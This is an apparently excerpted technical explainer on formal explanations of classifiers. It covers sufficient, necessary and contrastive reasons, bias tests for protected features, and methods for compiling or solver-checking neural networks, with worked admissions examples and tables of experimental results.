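Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, derived the complete reason by applying a single logical operation to each of the instance's values in turn. For the value Z, the result is true if both the formula is true with Z set to true, and either Z is true or the formula is also true with Z set to false. The function (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) reduces to X when Z is true and to Y when Z is false, so the result is X ∧ (Z ∨ Y). Then applying the operation to X and Y doesn't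 change this result. The operation also takes linear time on formulas in conjunctive normal form, the usual input format for SAT solvers, so it isn't limited to circuits.

### Necessary reasons

The complete reason X ∧ (Y ∨ Z) requires that X be true and that at least one of Y and Z be true. Darwiche and Ji call such conditions the necessary reasons for the decision. Formally, they are the prime implicates of the complete reason. An implicate of a formula is a disjunction of literals that is true whenever the formula is true, and it is prime if removing any literal would make it no longer an implicate.

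If only X becomes false, the decision changes to no. The same happens if Y and Z both become false, but changing only one of them has no effect. When all features are yes-or-no, the only way to violate a necessary reason is to flip every value in it, and this always changes the decision if the other features stay the same. When features can have more than two values, some violations change the decision and others may not.

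The proviso about the other features matters because if X and Z both become false, the instance violates the necessary reason X but still gets a yes, which Y¬Z now guarantees. So a necessary reason is necessary only for reaching the decision on the grounds that the original instance provides.

In their 2020 paper, Darwiche and Hirth used the same term more narrowly. They called a value necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, and called the necessary values together "the necessary reason" only if they were also the decision's sole sufficient reason. By that definition, X is a necessary value in the example, but the decision has no necessary reason because it has two sufficient reasons. The journal version no longer defines the term.

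Both versions prove that flipping exactly one necessary value always changes the decision. Flipping two at once may leave it unchanged. For example, the function (X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z) gives a yes when all three variables are true, and the only sufficient reason for that decision is XYZ. Flipping any one value changes the decision to no, but if X and Y are both flipped, the decision is still yes, with ¬X¬YZ as the new sufficient reason.

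### Contrastive explanations and hitting sets

People often want to know what would have changed a decision. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed so that the decision changes. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) formally defined this notion in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* and proved that one can derive all the contrastive explanations from all the sufficient reasons, and vice versa.

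In the example, the sufficient reasons involve the feature sets {X, Z} and {X, Y}. The decision can change only if at least one feature from each reason changes, because any reason left intact would still guarantee the decision. A set that contains at least one feature from every reason is called a hitting set. The features in any hitting set can be changed so that the decision changes, because the features outside it don't include all of any sufficient reason and so can't guarantee the decision. The minimal hitting sets, here {X} and {Y, Z}, are the contrastive explanations.

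Sufficient reasons can be derived from contrastive explanations in the same way. Guaranteeing the decision requires fixing at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, because if all the features in one of them were free to change, the decision could change too. If the contrastive explanations are {X} and {Y, Z}, the minimal sets that contain a feature from each are {X, Y} and {X, Z}, which are the sufficient reasons.

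For the applicant with four positive values, no feature belongs to all three reasons (WG, WFE and FEG), so the classifier would still admit this applicant if any single entry were wrong. Five pairs of features contain at least one feature from every reason: W and G, W and F, W and E, F and G, and E and G. If the applicant had a "no" on both features in any of these pairs, the classifier would reject them. It would still admit them with a "no" on both F and E, because WG would still hold.

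Ignatiev and colleagues based their proof on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. They combine the instance's values with the statement that the classifier makes a different decision, which produces a contradiction. A sufficient reason is a minimal group of values enough to cause the contradiction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal group whose removal resolves it. Existing programs for analysing contradictory constraints can therefore find both kinds of explanation with minor changes.

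The duality implies that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation, as Marques-Silva states in his survey. The duality is also useful when one kind of explanation is easier to compute than the other. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that one can list all the contrastive explanations for a decision tree in polynomial time, while there may be too many sufficient reasons to list. For each leaf with a different class, one finds the set of features that would have to change for the instance to reach it, then keeps only the minimal sets. Darwiche and Ji prove that a decision therefore has no more contrastive explanations than the tree has leaves with other classes.

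Contrastive explanations provably correspond to necessary reasons. For example, the contrastive explanation {Y, Z} lists the features to change, and changing them violates the necessary reason Y ∨ Z.

A contrastive explanation does not guarantee a different decision if other features change too. For example, the rejection of the first-time applicant with work experience described earlier has the single sufficient reason ¬E¬G (a failed exam and a poor GPA), so the contrastive explanations are {E} and {G}. Changing either feature would reverse the decision if the others stayed the same, but an applicant who reapplies is no longer a first-time applicant. On the second attempt, the probability of admission would be only 0.1218 with a pass in the exam, compared with 0.9057 with a good GPA.

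*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) addresses this problem with explanations that also state what has to stay the same, which is what makes them useful to someone who plans to reapply. The method changes the instance so that it gets the other decision, then finds a sufficient reason for the new decision. If our applicant passes the exam, the new reason is WFE, so admission is guaranteed only while W and F remain true. If the applicant raises the GPA instead, the reason is WG, and only W has to remain true.

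### "Even if ... because"

Darwiche and Hirth also use sufficient reasons to define some everyday statements about decisions precisely. They say that a classifier made a decision because of certain values if those values are the only sufficient reason for it. By this definition, the classifier rejected the applicant above because of the failed exam and the poor GPA. No such statement can be made about the admission of the applicant with four positive values, because that decision has three sufficient reasons.

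In the statement "the decision sticks even if ρ were different, because τ", ρ and τ are sets of the instance's values. The statement is true if, after we flip every value in ρ, the complete reason for the decision on the new instance is exactly τ. Both instances then get the same decision, because τ also belongs to the original instance and guarantees the decision wherever it occurs.

For the applicant with four positive values, the table of sixteen applicants supports three such statements. The classifier would still admit this applicant

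- even if the GPA were poor, because of W, F and E;
- even without work experience, because of F, E and G;
- even with a failed exam, because of W and G.

The definition is strict. If the rejected applicant had no work experience either, the classifier would still reject them, but the rejection would have three sufficient reasons: ¬W¬E, ¬W¬G and ¬E¬G. We could say that the decision sticks "even if" the applicant had no work experience, but we couldn't complete the sentence with a single "because" when there are three reasons.

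### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Some features, such as gender and ethnicity, may be protected, meaning that a decision should not depend on them. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Two theorems connect these definitions to sufficient reasons.

**A decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.** If some reason contains no protected feature, changing the protected features leaves that reason intact, so the decision can't change. If every reason contains one, the unprotected values don't include a complete sufficient reason, so they don't guarantee the decision, and some change to the protected features alone will alter it.

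**A classifier is biased exactly when some sufficient reason for some decision contains a protected feature.** A biased classifier makes at least one biased decision, and by the first theorem every reason for that decision contains a protected feature. Conversely, if we remove the protected features from a reason that contains them, the remaining values no longer guarantee the decision, because the reason was minimal. Some instance with these values therefore gets a different decision. If we give that instance the protected values we removed, it contains the whole reason and gets the original decision. Changing only protected features has changed the decision, so the classifier is biased.

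Darwiche and Hirth illustrate the theorems with a different admissions classifier. It admits applicants with a good GPA (G) if they also passed the exam (E), are male (M) or come from a rich hometown (R). The protected features are M and R.

Bob has a good GPA, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. The sufficient reasons for his admission are GM (good GPA and male) and GR (good GPA and rich hometown). The decision is biased because each reason contains a protected feature, even though the two reasons have no protected feature in common. Changing only Bob's gender or only his hometown would not affect the decision, so an auditor who tested one protected feature at a time would miss the bias. It shows only when both change, as with Nancy, who also has a good GPA and failed the exam but is rejected because she is not male and does not come from a rich hometown.

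Lisa has a good GPA, passed the exam, is not male and comes from a rich hometown. The classifier admits her for two sufficient reasons, which are her good GPA and exam pass (GE) and her good GPA and rich hometown (GR). The decision is unbiased because GE guarantees it whatever her gender and hometown. But GR contains a protected feature, hometown, so the classifier is biased and must make a biased decision about someone else. The proof shows how to find such a person. Removing R from GR leaves only G, which is not sufficient, since Nancy has a good GPA and was rejected. If we change only Nancy's hometown, the classifier admits her, so its decision to reject her was biased.

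Such a revelation depends on which decision one happens to examine. In a further example from Darwiche and Hirth, the only protected feature is R, and the classifier admits

- first-time applicants (F) who passed the exam and have a good GPA or work experience (W);
- repeat applicants who passed the exam and come from a rich hometown;
- anyone from a rich hometown with a good GPA and work experience.

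It admits all three of the following applicants, who all passed the exam and have a good GPA and work experience.

| Applicant | First-time applicant | Rich hometown | Sufficient reasons | Is the decision biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | no | yes | EGR, EWR, E¬FR, GWR | yes |
| Robin | yes | yes | EFG, EFW, EGR, EWR, GWR | no |
| April | yes | no | EFG, EFW | no |

Robin's reasons show that the classifier is biased, but April's do not. Someone who had only April's explanation could not rule out bias elsewhere.

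A missing reason can lead to the wrong verdict about bias. Suppose Z is a protected feature in the function (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z), and X, Y and Z are all true. If XZ were the only known reason, the decision would look biased, but it isn't, because XY is also a sufficient reason and doesn't include Z.

The complete reason can be used to test a decision for bias without listing its sufficient reasons. The test replaces every unprotected value in the complete reason with "true", and the decision is unbiased exactly when the result is always true. Bob's complete reason, G ∧ (M ∨ R), becomes M ∨ R, which can be false, so his decision is biased. Lisa's, G ∧ (E ∨ R), becomes true whatever the value of R, so hers is unbiased. The test takes linear time on a circuit.

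### Bias through other features

Under these definitions, a classifier is either biased or not. A single biased decision among billions of possible instances makes it biased, even if no real person has that combination of values. The definitions also don't depend on who benefits, so favouring applicants from rich hometowns counts the same as favouring those from poor ones.

More seriously, they cover only protected features that the classifier receives as inputs. If a university removes gender from its application data, no sufficient reason can include gender, so none of the classifier's decisions can count as gender-biased. But other features may reveal an applicant's gender, and *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) notes that models can infer sensitive features from such proxies. Most methods for finding proxies look for correlations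 between variables, although the relationships may not be linear.

One partial remedy is to treat known proxies as protected. Darwiche and Hirth include zip codes in their examples of protected features. But an auditor first has to know which features are proxies, and sometimes only a combination of features reveals the protected one.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* gives an example based on a German credit dataset. A small neural network classifies Yahya, a male applicant, as a good credit risk. One sufficient reason for this decision includes his age, his savings, the duration of his last credit, the purpose of the loan (a car) and his marital status (single), but not his gender. However, the paper finds no woman in the data who was single and wanted a loan for a car, so every real applicant covered by this reason is a man.

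The paper captures such cases by adding background knowledge, a set of constraints that all real individuals satisfy. A feature is a proxy for a protected one if, in some context, its value lets us infer the protected value when the context alone does not. In Yahya's case, the context is that the loan is for a car, and being single is the proxy for being male. A sufficient reason is a factor of proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected feature but all the real people it applies to have the same protected value.

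The paper also proves that whenever a proxy exists, two classifiers can agree on every real person while only one is biased under Darwiche and Hirth's definition. For example, an unbiased classifier becomes biased if its decision is reversed for one single woman who wants a car loan and differs from a real male applicant only in gender, because the two then get different decisions. But if the background knowledge is right, no such woman exists, and every real applicant gets the same decision as before.

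This is a convincing objection to using the original definition as a test of discrimination, but the new definition is only as reliable as its background knowledge. The paper's appendix explains a decision about Hawa, a single woman who wants a loan for a car, a combination the constraint rules out. If women like her do apply, the constraint is false and Yahya's reason doesn't apply only to men. One reason is also not enough to show that his decision was biased, since the decision may have others that cover women.

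Even with the constraint, the paper concludes that the network treated Yahya fairly. It pairs his reason with a counterpart for women that has the same age, savings and credit duration but a different marital status, and finds that the counterpart also leads to a good rating. The comparison relies on a mapping that determines which men and women count as equally creditworthy. Sufficient reasons can't supply that mapping, so someone has to choose it before the audit.

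## How can a neural network be turned into a logical formula?

The algorithms for Bayesian networks need the decision function as a diagram or circuit. The decision functions of some neural networks can also be represented this way, because a neuron with yes-or-no inputs computes the same kind of function as a naive Bayes classifier.

A neuron, or unit, applies an activation function to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. With a step activation, the output is 1 if this total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Darwiche points out that if the inputs are also 0 or 1, the naive Bayes compiler can compile the neuron too.

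The admissions classifier can be written as a neuron. Its weights are the losses calculated earlier: 5.38 for work experience, 2.23 for a first application, 1.33 for the exam and 5.57 for the GPA. Its bias is −8.68, the score of an applicant with none of the four. The neuron outputs 1 for exactly the applicants the classifier admits.

### The formula of a single neuron

Consider a neuron with three inputs, A, B and C, whose weights are 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, and whose bias is −0.52. It has eight possible inputs:

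| A | B | C | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.57 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |

The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true, so its formula is (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C).

The compiler finds this function without listing all the inputs. Suppose it tests A, then B, then C. If A is 1 and B is 0, the total before C is added is 0.63. If A is 0 and B is 1, it is 0.43. In both cases the output is 1 if C is 0, and 0 if C is 1, so the two paths can share a node for C. The finished diagram has four nodes, one for A, two for B and one for C.

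When A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, all three conditions hold. Any two of them guarantee the output, but no single one does, so the sufficient reasons are AB, A¬C and B¬C.

*On Training Neurons with Bounded Compilations* (Kennedy, Kindo and Choi, 2023) shows how to turn any such neuron into a naive Bayes classifier. In our example, the prior probability of class 1 is about 0.501. A is present in 64% of class 1 and 36% of class 0, B in 62% and 38%, and C in 37% and 63%. With a threshold of 0.50, this classifier makes the same decision as the neuron on all eight inputs.

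### Whole-number weights

Compiling a single neuron is NP-hard, for the same reason as compiling naive Bayes. But *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses an algorithm that is fast when the weights and the threshold (the bias with its sign reversed) are whole numbers of moderate size. The algorithm takes O(nW) time, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold.

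The bound holds because the algorithm only has to track the sum of the weights so far as it goes through the inputs. Two paths with the same sum can share a node. If the weights are whole numbers, this sum is a whole number between −W and W, so there are at most 2W + 1 nodes for each input. A neuron with 256 inputs and a W of 2,560 needs at most about 1.3 million nodes, whereas the general bound for naive Bayes is on the order of 2¹²⁸.

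This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because each extra digit in the weights makes W about ten times larger. The running time is therefore polynomial in the magnitude of the weights but exponential in their number of digits. Computer scientists call such algorithms pseudo-polynomial.

Trained weights are rarely whole numbers, so Shi and colleagues multiply them by a constant and drop the decimals. If we multiply the example neuron's weights by 10 first, we get 11, 9 and −10 with a threshold of 5, and all eight outputs stay the same. If we drop the decimals without multiplying, we get 1, 0 and −1 with a threshold of 0. The neuron then wrongly outputs 1 when all the inputs are 0 and when only A and C are 1.

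A larger constant preserves more of the original behaviour but increases W and therefore the possible size of the diagram. If rounding changes any outputs, the sufficient reasons are guaranteed only for the rounded network.

Kennedy and colleagues instead choose whole-number weights during training, with a fixed limit on W. Minimising the neuron's prediction error under these constraints is NP-hard, so they train the neuron as a naive Bayes classifier, choosing the weights that make the training data as a whole most probable. Each weight's effect on this probability can be calculated separately, so a program can find the best weight for the first feature under every possible limit, then the best weights for the first two features, and so on. With n features and a limit of B, this takes O(nB²) time.

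Kennedy and colleagues' method can also approximate a neuron already trained in the usual way. They tested this on all 45 pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. Their method gave higher accuracy and much smaller diagrams than dropping decimals, so it is the better choice for single neurons.

### From neurons to a network

If every neuron in a network has a step activation, the signals between neurons are 0 or 1. We can therefore compile each neuron into its own circuit and connect these circuits in the same way as the neurons. The result is one logical circuit with the same inputs as the network.

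Training usually requires smooth activations because it adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the output, and most small changes don't affect the output of a step function. In experiments from 2019, Shih, Darwiche and Choi trained a network with sigmoid activations, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1, then replaced them with step functions and kept the weights. Any reasons computed afterwards apply to the network with step functions.

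Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, give a small example of a complete network. It has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and three hidden neurons:

- h₁ is on if at least two of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ hold.
- h₂ is on if at least two of the inputs are off.
- h₃ is on if at least two of the inputs are on.

The output neuron is on if at least two of h₁, h₂ and ¬h₃ hold. Since h₂ is on exactly when h₃ is off, h₂ and ¬h₃ always have the same truth value, so together they decide the output and h₁ has no effect. The network therefore outputs yes exactly when at least two inputs are off. When all three inputs are off, any two of them form a sufficient reason.

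We can see this here because the network is tiny. In general, the connected circuit represents the network exactly but doesn't make questions about it easy to answer. For example, h₂ and h₃ depend on the same inputs and are never on together, so h₂ ∧ h₃ is never true. We would miss this if we checked the neurons separately, because each one can be on. A large circuit has many such dependencies, and deciding whether its output can ever be 1 is NP-complete.

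A sentential decision diagram, or SDD, removes this difficulty. A decision diagram of the kind used for naive Bayes branches on one variable at a time. An SDD can branch on conditions about a whole group of variables, exactly one of which holds for any input. For the neuron with inputs A, B and C, an SDD can treat A and B as a group:

- If A and B are both 1, the output is 1.
- If exactly one of them is 1, the output is 1 if C is 0.
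- If neither is 1, the output is 0.

Each case combines a condition on A and B with a condition on C. The two conditions share no variables, so if each can be true separately, they can be true together. Larger groups are divided in the same way. We can therefore test whether an SDD can be true, or count the inputs for which it is true, by working from the smallest groups upwards. To check whether some of an instance's values are sufficient, we fix them in the SDD and test whether the opposite decision is still possible.

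A compiler can start with the SDDs of the first layer's neurons and combine them with "and", "or" and "not", following the circuit, until it has one SDD for the output. In Bertossi and León's example, the redundant neurons disappear during this process. Every OBDD is also an SDD, and for some functions the smallest SDD is exponentially smaller than the smallest OBDD. But the SDD of a particular network may not be small, and it can become too large while the compiler is still combining neurons.

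### Learning a diagram by asking questions

In 2019, Shih, Darwiche and Choi took another approach, in which a program learns the diagram through queries about the network. They designed it for binarized neural networks, in which the weights and the signals between neurons are all −1 or +1. Each neuron only checks whether enough of its inputs have the right sign. Shih's master's thesis, *Explaining Classifiers* (2019), describes the method in detail.

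The method relies on an earlier translation of these networks into logic. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gave the first exact representation of a deep neural network as a Boolean formula. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can answer questions about this representation.

The learning program starts with a very simple diagram as its first guess. It then repeats three steps:

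1. The solver looks for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree.
2. If it finds one, the program runs the network on further inputs to locate the mistake, and adds a node to the diagram.
3. If there is no such input, the diagram is correct and the program stops.

The number of solver calls grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the final diagram, and the number of times the program runs the network grows roughly with the square of the node count. To keep the diagrams small, Shih and his co-authors usually compiled the network only for images that differ from one chosen image in at most r pixels.

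They trained two networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 8s. A binarized network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons was 94% accurate. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter to different parts of an image, was 97% accurate. It had 256 inputs, one for each pixel of a 16 × 16 black-and-white image. The table shows the size of the convolutional network's diagrams for regions around one image of a 0 and one of an 8. A size of zero means every image in the region gets the same decision.

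| Pixels that may change | Images in the region | Nodes around the 0 | Nodes around the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,796,417 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 177,589,057 | 12 | 64 |
| 5 | 8,987,138,113 | 220 | 573 |
| 6 | 377,519,940,289 | 1,469 | 3,345 |

The network misclassified 20,413,779 of the images within six changes of the 0, or about 0.005%, and 181,664,350 of those within six changes of the 8, or about 0.05%. A solver that only searches for a mistake would find one in each region, but wouldn't show that mistakes are about nine times as common around the 8.

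The sufficient reasons also apply only within each region. For the 0, Shih found a reason that fixed 4 of the 256 pixels when up to five pixels could change, but the one he found for up to six changes fixed 12. He also tried a drawing of a smile, which is neither digit. With up to five changes, its reason fixed 19 pixels, compared with 12 for the 8. Shih suggests that the network's behaviour is less structured near an image unlike those it was trained on.

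### Three white pixels that guarantee a zero

Shi and colleagues compiled a convolutional network into an SDD that covers all possible 16 × 16 images. The network distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy. Its SDD had only 5,900 nodes, although there are 2²⁵⁶ possible images, a number with 78 digits.

One correctly classified 0 had a sufficient reason of only three white pixels. The network classifies every image with these three pixels white as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are. These images make up one eighth of all possible images.

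The network classifies every image in which the three pixels are white as a 0, so the reason can be used to construct images that it misclassifies. Shi and colleagues kept those pixels white and changed the others to make images that look nothing like a 0 to a person.

High accuracy does not rule out this behaviour. Any image of a 1 that contained all three white pixels would be misclassified, so such images can make up at most 1.26% of the images used to measure accuracy. The network could therefore rely on a few pixels that happen to separate the 0s and 1s in the data, without recognising the shape of either digit.

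This early demonstration used two digits and small black-and-white images. It shows that an exact explanation can reveal a weakness that accuracy doesn't, but it doesn't show that the method works for the much larger networks now in use.

### Similar accuracy, different robustness

We can also check a compiled network for robustness. The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of feature changes that would reverse it. In a decision diagram, this is the length of the shortest path to the opposite answer, where an edge has length zero if it matches the instance and one if it doesn't. Finding this length takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

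For the neuron with inputs A, B and C, the robustness is 2 when A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, because all three conditions hold and two must fail before the output changes. It is also 2 for the opposite input, where none of the conditions hold. For the other six inputs, one change is enough, so the robustness is 1. The average robustness over all eight inputs is 1.25.

Shi and colleagues call this average the model robustness. They calculated it for two networks trained on the same handwritten digits:

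| | Accuracy | Model robustness |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 98.18% | 11.77 |
| Second network | 96.93% | 3.62 |

The networks' accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points, but altering the first network's decision takes, on average, more than three times as many pixel changes as altering the second's.

However, the average gives equal weight to every possible image, and almost all of these look like random noise. The second network could in principle be just as robust as the first on actual handwriting. One could check this by using the compiled networks to calculate the robustness for real images of digits.

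### What researchers have compiled since

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds diagrams for binarized networks directly from the neurons, instead of learning them from queries. A neuron in such a network checks whether at least k of n conditions hold, so its diagram only has to track how many have held so far. This takes on the order of k(n − k) nodes. The program then combines the neurons' diagrams into diagrams for the whole network.

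It handled networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, and was much faster than the learning method. Zhang and colleagues also used it to compute sufficient reasons. But like the learning method, it compiled networks only for chosen regions of inputs, while Shi and colleagues compiled their 256-input network for all images, so the input counts aren't directly comparable.

Bertossi and León compiled a whole binarized network, but a much smaller one, with 13 yes-or-no inputs and 13 hidden neurons. It predicts whether homes in a Californian neighbourhood are worth more than average. Translating the network into a formula took 1.3 hours, and turning the formula into a circuit took less than a second. The final circuit has 18,671 nodes, which is more than the 8,192 rows needed for a table of the network's decisions on every possible input.

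Bertossi and León still found the circuit useful for computing Shap scores, which measure feature importance. Computing them for 100 instances took 4.2 minutes with the circuit and 7.7 hours with the original network. Compilation can therefore be worthwhile when there are many decisions to explain, even if the circuit is large.

More recent work suggests that exact compilation is still difficult. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) uses approximate diagrams for threshold classifiers because exact ones can't be built efficiently in general. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that a compiler called d4 can handle formulas that no SDD compiler can, such as the rules of a 6 × 6 Sudoku, but not those of the usual 9 × 9 puzzle. It does this by producing a less restricted kind of circuit, which is harder to combine with other circuits but still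 allows fast counting. One can therefore check whether a set of values is sufficient by counting how many of the instances that contain it get the same decision.

One can also leave the network uncompiled and use a solver to answer each question separately, as Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) do in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. This avoids building a circuit that covers every possible input, but each new question requires another search.

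## How are reasons found for neural networks with real-valued inputs?

Compilation requires binary inputs and signals, but most networks use real numbers, such as a pixel's brightness or the output of a ReLU. Ignatiev and colleagues, who defined sufficient reasons through abduction, also showed how to compute them for such networks without writing out the decision function. They describe the network as a set of constraints and use a solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy all the constraints. Finding one reason requires running the solver only once for each feature.

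### Freeing one feature at a time

The method is the procedure from the introduction, which starts with the whole instance fixed and tries to free one feature at a time. A solver now does the checking. For each feature, the procedure does the following:

1. It frees the feature, which may now take any value, as may all the features freed earlier.
2. It asks the solver for an input that keeps the values still fixed but gets a different class.
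3. If there is no such input, the feature stays free. If the solver finds one, called a counterexample, the procedure fixes the feature again.

The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason, because the procedure leaves a feature free only if the solver has proved that the decision can't change.

The final set is also minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed from it without losing sufficiency. When the procedure tried to free a feature A that ended up in the final set, the solver found a counterexample, an input with a different class that matched the instance on every other feature still fixed at that point. Those features included the rest of the final set, because later steps only free more features. The same counterexample therefore shows that the final set without A isn't sufficient. This holds for every feature in the set, so one pass is enough, and an instance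 with n features needs n questions to the solver.

As before, the order of the features determines which reason the procedure finds. In the earlier example with the whole numbers 3 and 2, the output is 1 unless both numbers are zero or less. If the procedure starts by freeing the first number, it has to keep the second, so the reason is that the second number is 2. If it starts with the second number, the reason is that the first number is 3.

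### Writing a ReLU as constraints

A ReLU isn't linear, but it consists of two linear pieces, one for negative totals and one for all others. Ignatiev and colleagues use an encoding by Fischetti and Jo that adds two variables for each unit. If the unit has inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights a₁ to aₙ, a bias b and an output y, the constraints are:

- a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b = y − s, where y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0;
- if z = 1, then y ≤ 0;
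- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0.

Here s holds the negative part of the total, and z is a switch that is either 0 or 1. Suppose the total is 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the total is −2, so the only solution is y = 0, s = 2 and z = 1. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the total is 4, which gives y = 4, s = 0 and z = 0. The switch prevents y and s from both being positive. Without it, y = 10 and s = 6 would also satisfy the equation for a total of 4.

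Applying the same constraints to every unit and linking them layer by layer describes the whole network. The last constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. Many networks end with a softmax step, which turns the scores into probabilities, but the encoding can omit it because it doesn't change which class scores highest.

The single-unit network from the introduction, which applies a ReLU to x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and predicts class 1 if the result is above zero, shows how the solver uses these constraints. The inputs can now be any numbers from 0 to 1, and the instance is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. To test whether x₂ is needed, we fix only x₁ = 1 and require y = 0. This gives 0.5 + x₂ = −s, which is impossible because neither x₂ nor s can be negative, so x₂ can stay free. If we free x₁ too, then x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and s = 0.5 is a solution, so x₁ has to stay fixed.

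Constraints of this kind form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which every constraint is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Finding a solution is easy once all the switches are set, but a network with 20 ReLUs has about a million possible settings, and one with 40 has about a trillion. A MILP solver tries to rule out many settings at once. SMT solvers, which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic, can solve the same problems.

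### Finding a smallest reason

The deletion procedure finds a minimal reason, which may not be the shortest. To find a shortest one, Ignatiev and colleagues use the link between sufficient reasons and hitting sets. Every counterexample differs from the instance on some set of features, and any sufficient reason must include at least one of them, or it would allow the counterexample. The algorithm collects these sets and repeats two steps:

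1. It finds a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each set collected so far.
2. It asks the solver whether this candidate is sufficient. If it is, the algorithm stops. If not, the solver returns a counterexample, and the algorithm adds the features on which it differs from the instance to the collection.

Take the university applicant with four positive values, whose reasons are WG, WFE and FEG. The algorithm might run like this:

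| Candidate | Counterexample found by the solver | Set added to the collection |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | an applicant without W and G | {W, G} |
| W | an applicant without F and G | {F, G} |
| G | an applicant without W and F | {W, F} |
| WG | none | |

No feature belongs to all three sets, so no reason can have just one feature. WG has two and is sufficient, so it is a shortest reason.

The algorithm can stop early, as it did here, but in the worst case it needs exponentially many questions. Each step also requires finding a smallest hitting set, which is a hard problem.

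### What the first experiments found

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 small datasets with 9 to 32 features. The networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units and were at least 92% accurate. Each algorithm had 30 minutes on a laptop to explain all the instances in a dataset. The table gives averages with the MILP solver CPLEX for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Length of a minimal reason | Time (seconds) | Length of a smallest reason | Time (seconds) |
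|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 | 4.86 | 0.41 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 | 7.89 | 5.14 |
| australian | 14 | 8.79 | 0.33 | not finished | |
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 0.07 | 6.44 | 0.67 |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | not finished | |

Finding a minimal reason took less than a second on average, but many of the reasons were long. On most of the datasets, some instances had a reason that included every feature. On the nine datasets where both algorithms finished, minimal reasons fixed 58% of the features on average and smallest reasons fixed 53%. Ignatiev and colleagues doubted that this reduction was worth the extra time, and their results support that view.

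The SMT solver Yices2 was sometimes faster than CPLEX but less predictable. On the cleve dataset, its slowest minimal reason took 61 seconds to find, compared with 0.6 seconds for CPLEX.

Shih and colleagues had also used the voting dataset. They found that it took at least nine votes to guarantee that their naive Bayes classifier would label one congressman a Republican. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks on the same data and found reasons of three to five votes for the same record. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better and so allow shorter explanations. The comparison shows only that the networks' decisions about this congressman depended on fewer votes. It doesn't show which method is better at finding reasons, because both are exact and nine votes is the minimum for that naive Bayes classifier.

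Reasons were much harder to find for images. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden units that distinguished two handwritten digits, a minimal reason took 53 seconds to find on average and fixed 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. The SMT solvers found no reason for any image within an hour, and neither type of solver found a smallest reason.

The order in which the procedure went through the pixels also visibly affected the reason it found. When it went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom, which gives a person little idea of why the image is a 1 or a 3. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre kept the middle of the image instead, and the resulting reason was equally correct.

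### Limiting how far the free features can move

One cause of such long reasons is that a free pixel can take any value, so the guarantee has to cover images that look like random noise. Later methods usually let each free feature move by at most a small distance, ε, from its value in the instance. Let x be the instance, f the classifier and S a set of features. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, call S a robust explanation if

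f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ such that x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each feature i in S, and |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for each feature j outside S.

The set S is optimal if removing any feature from it would break this guarantee. Other papers call such sets distance-restricted explanations. The deletion procedure and the proof that its result is minimal stay the same, and only the query given to the solver changes.

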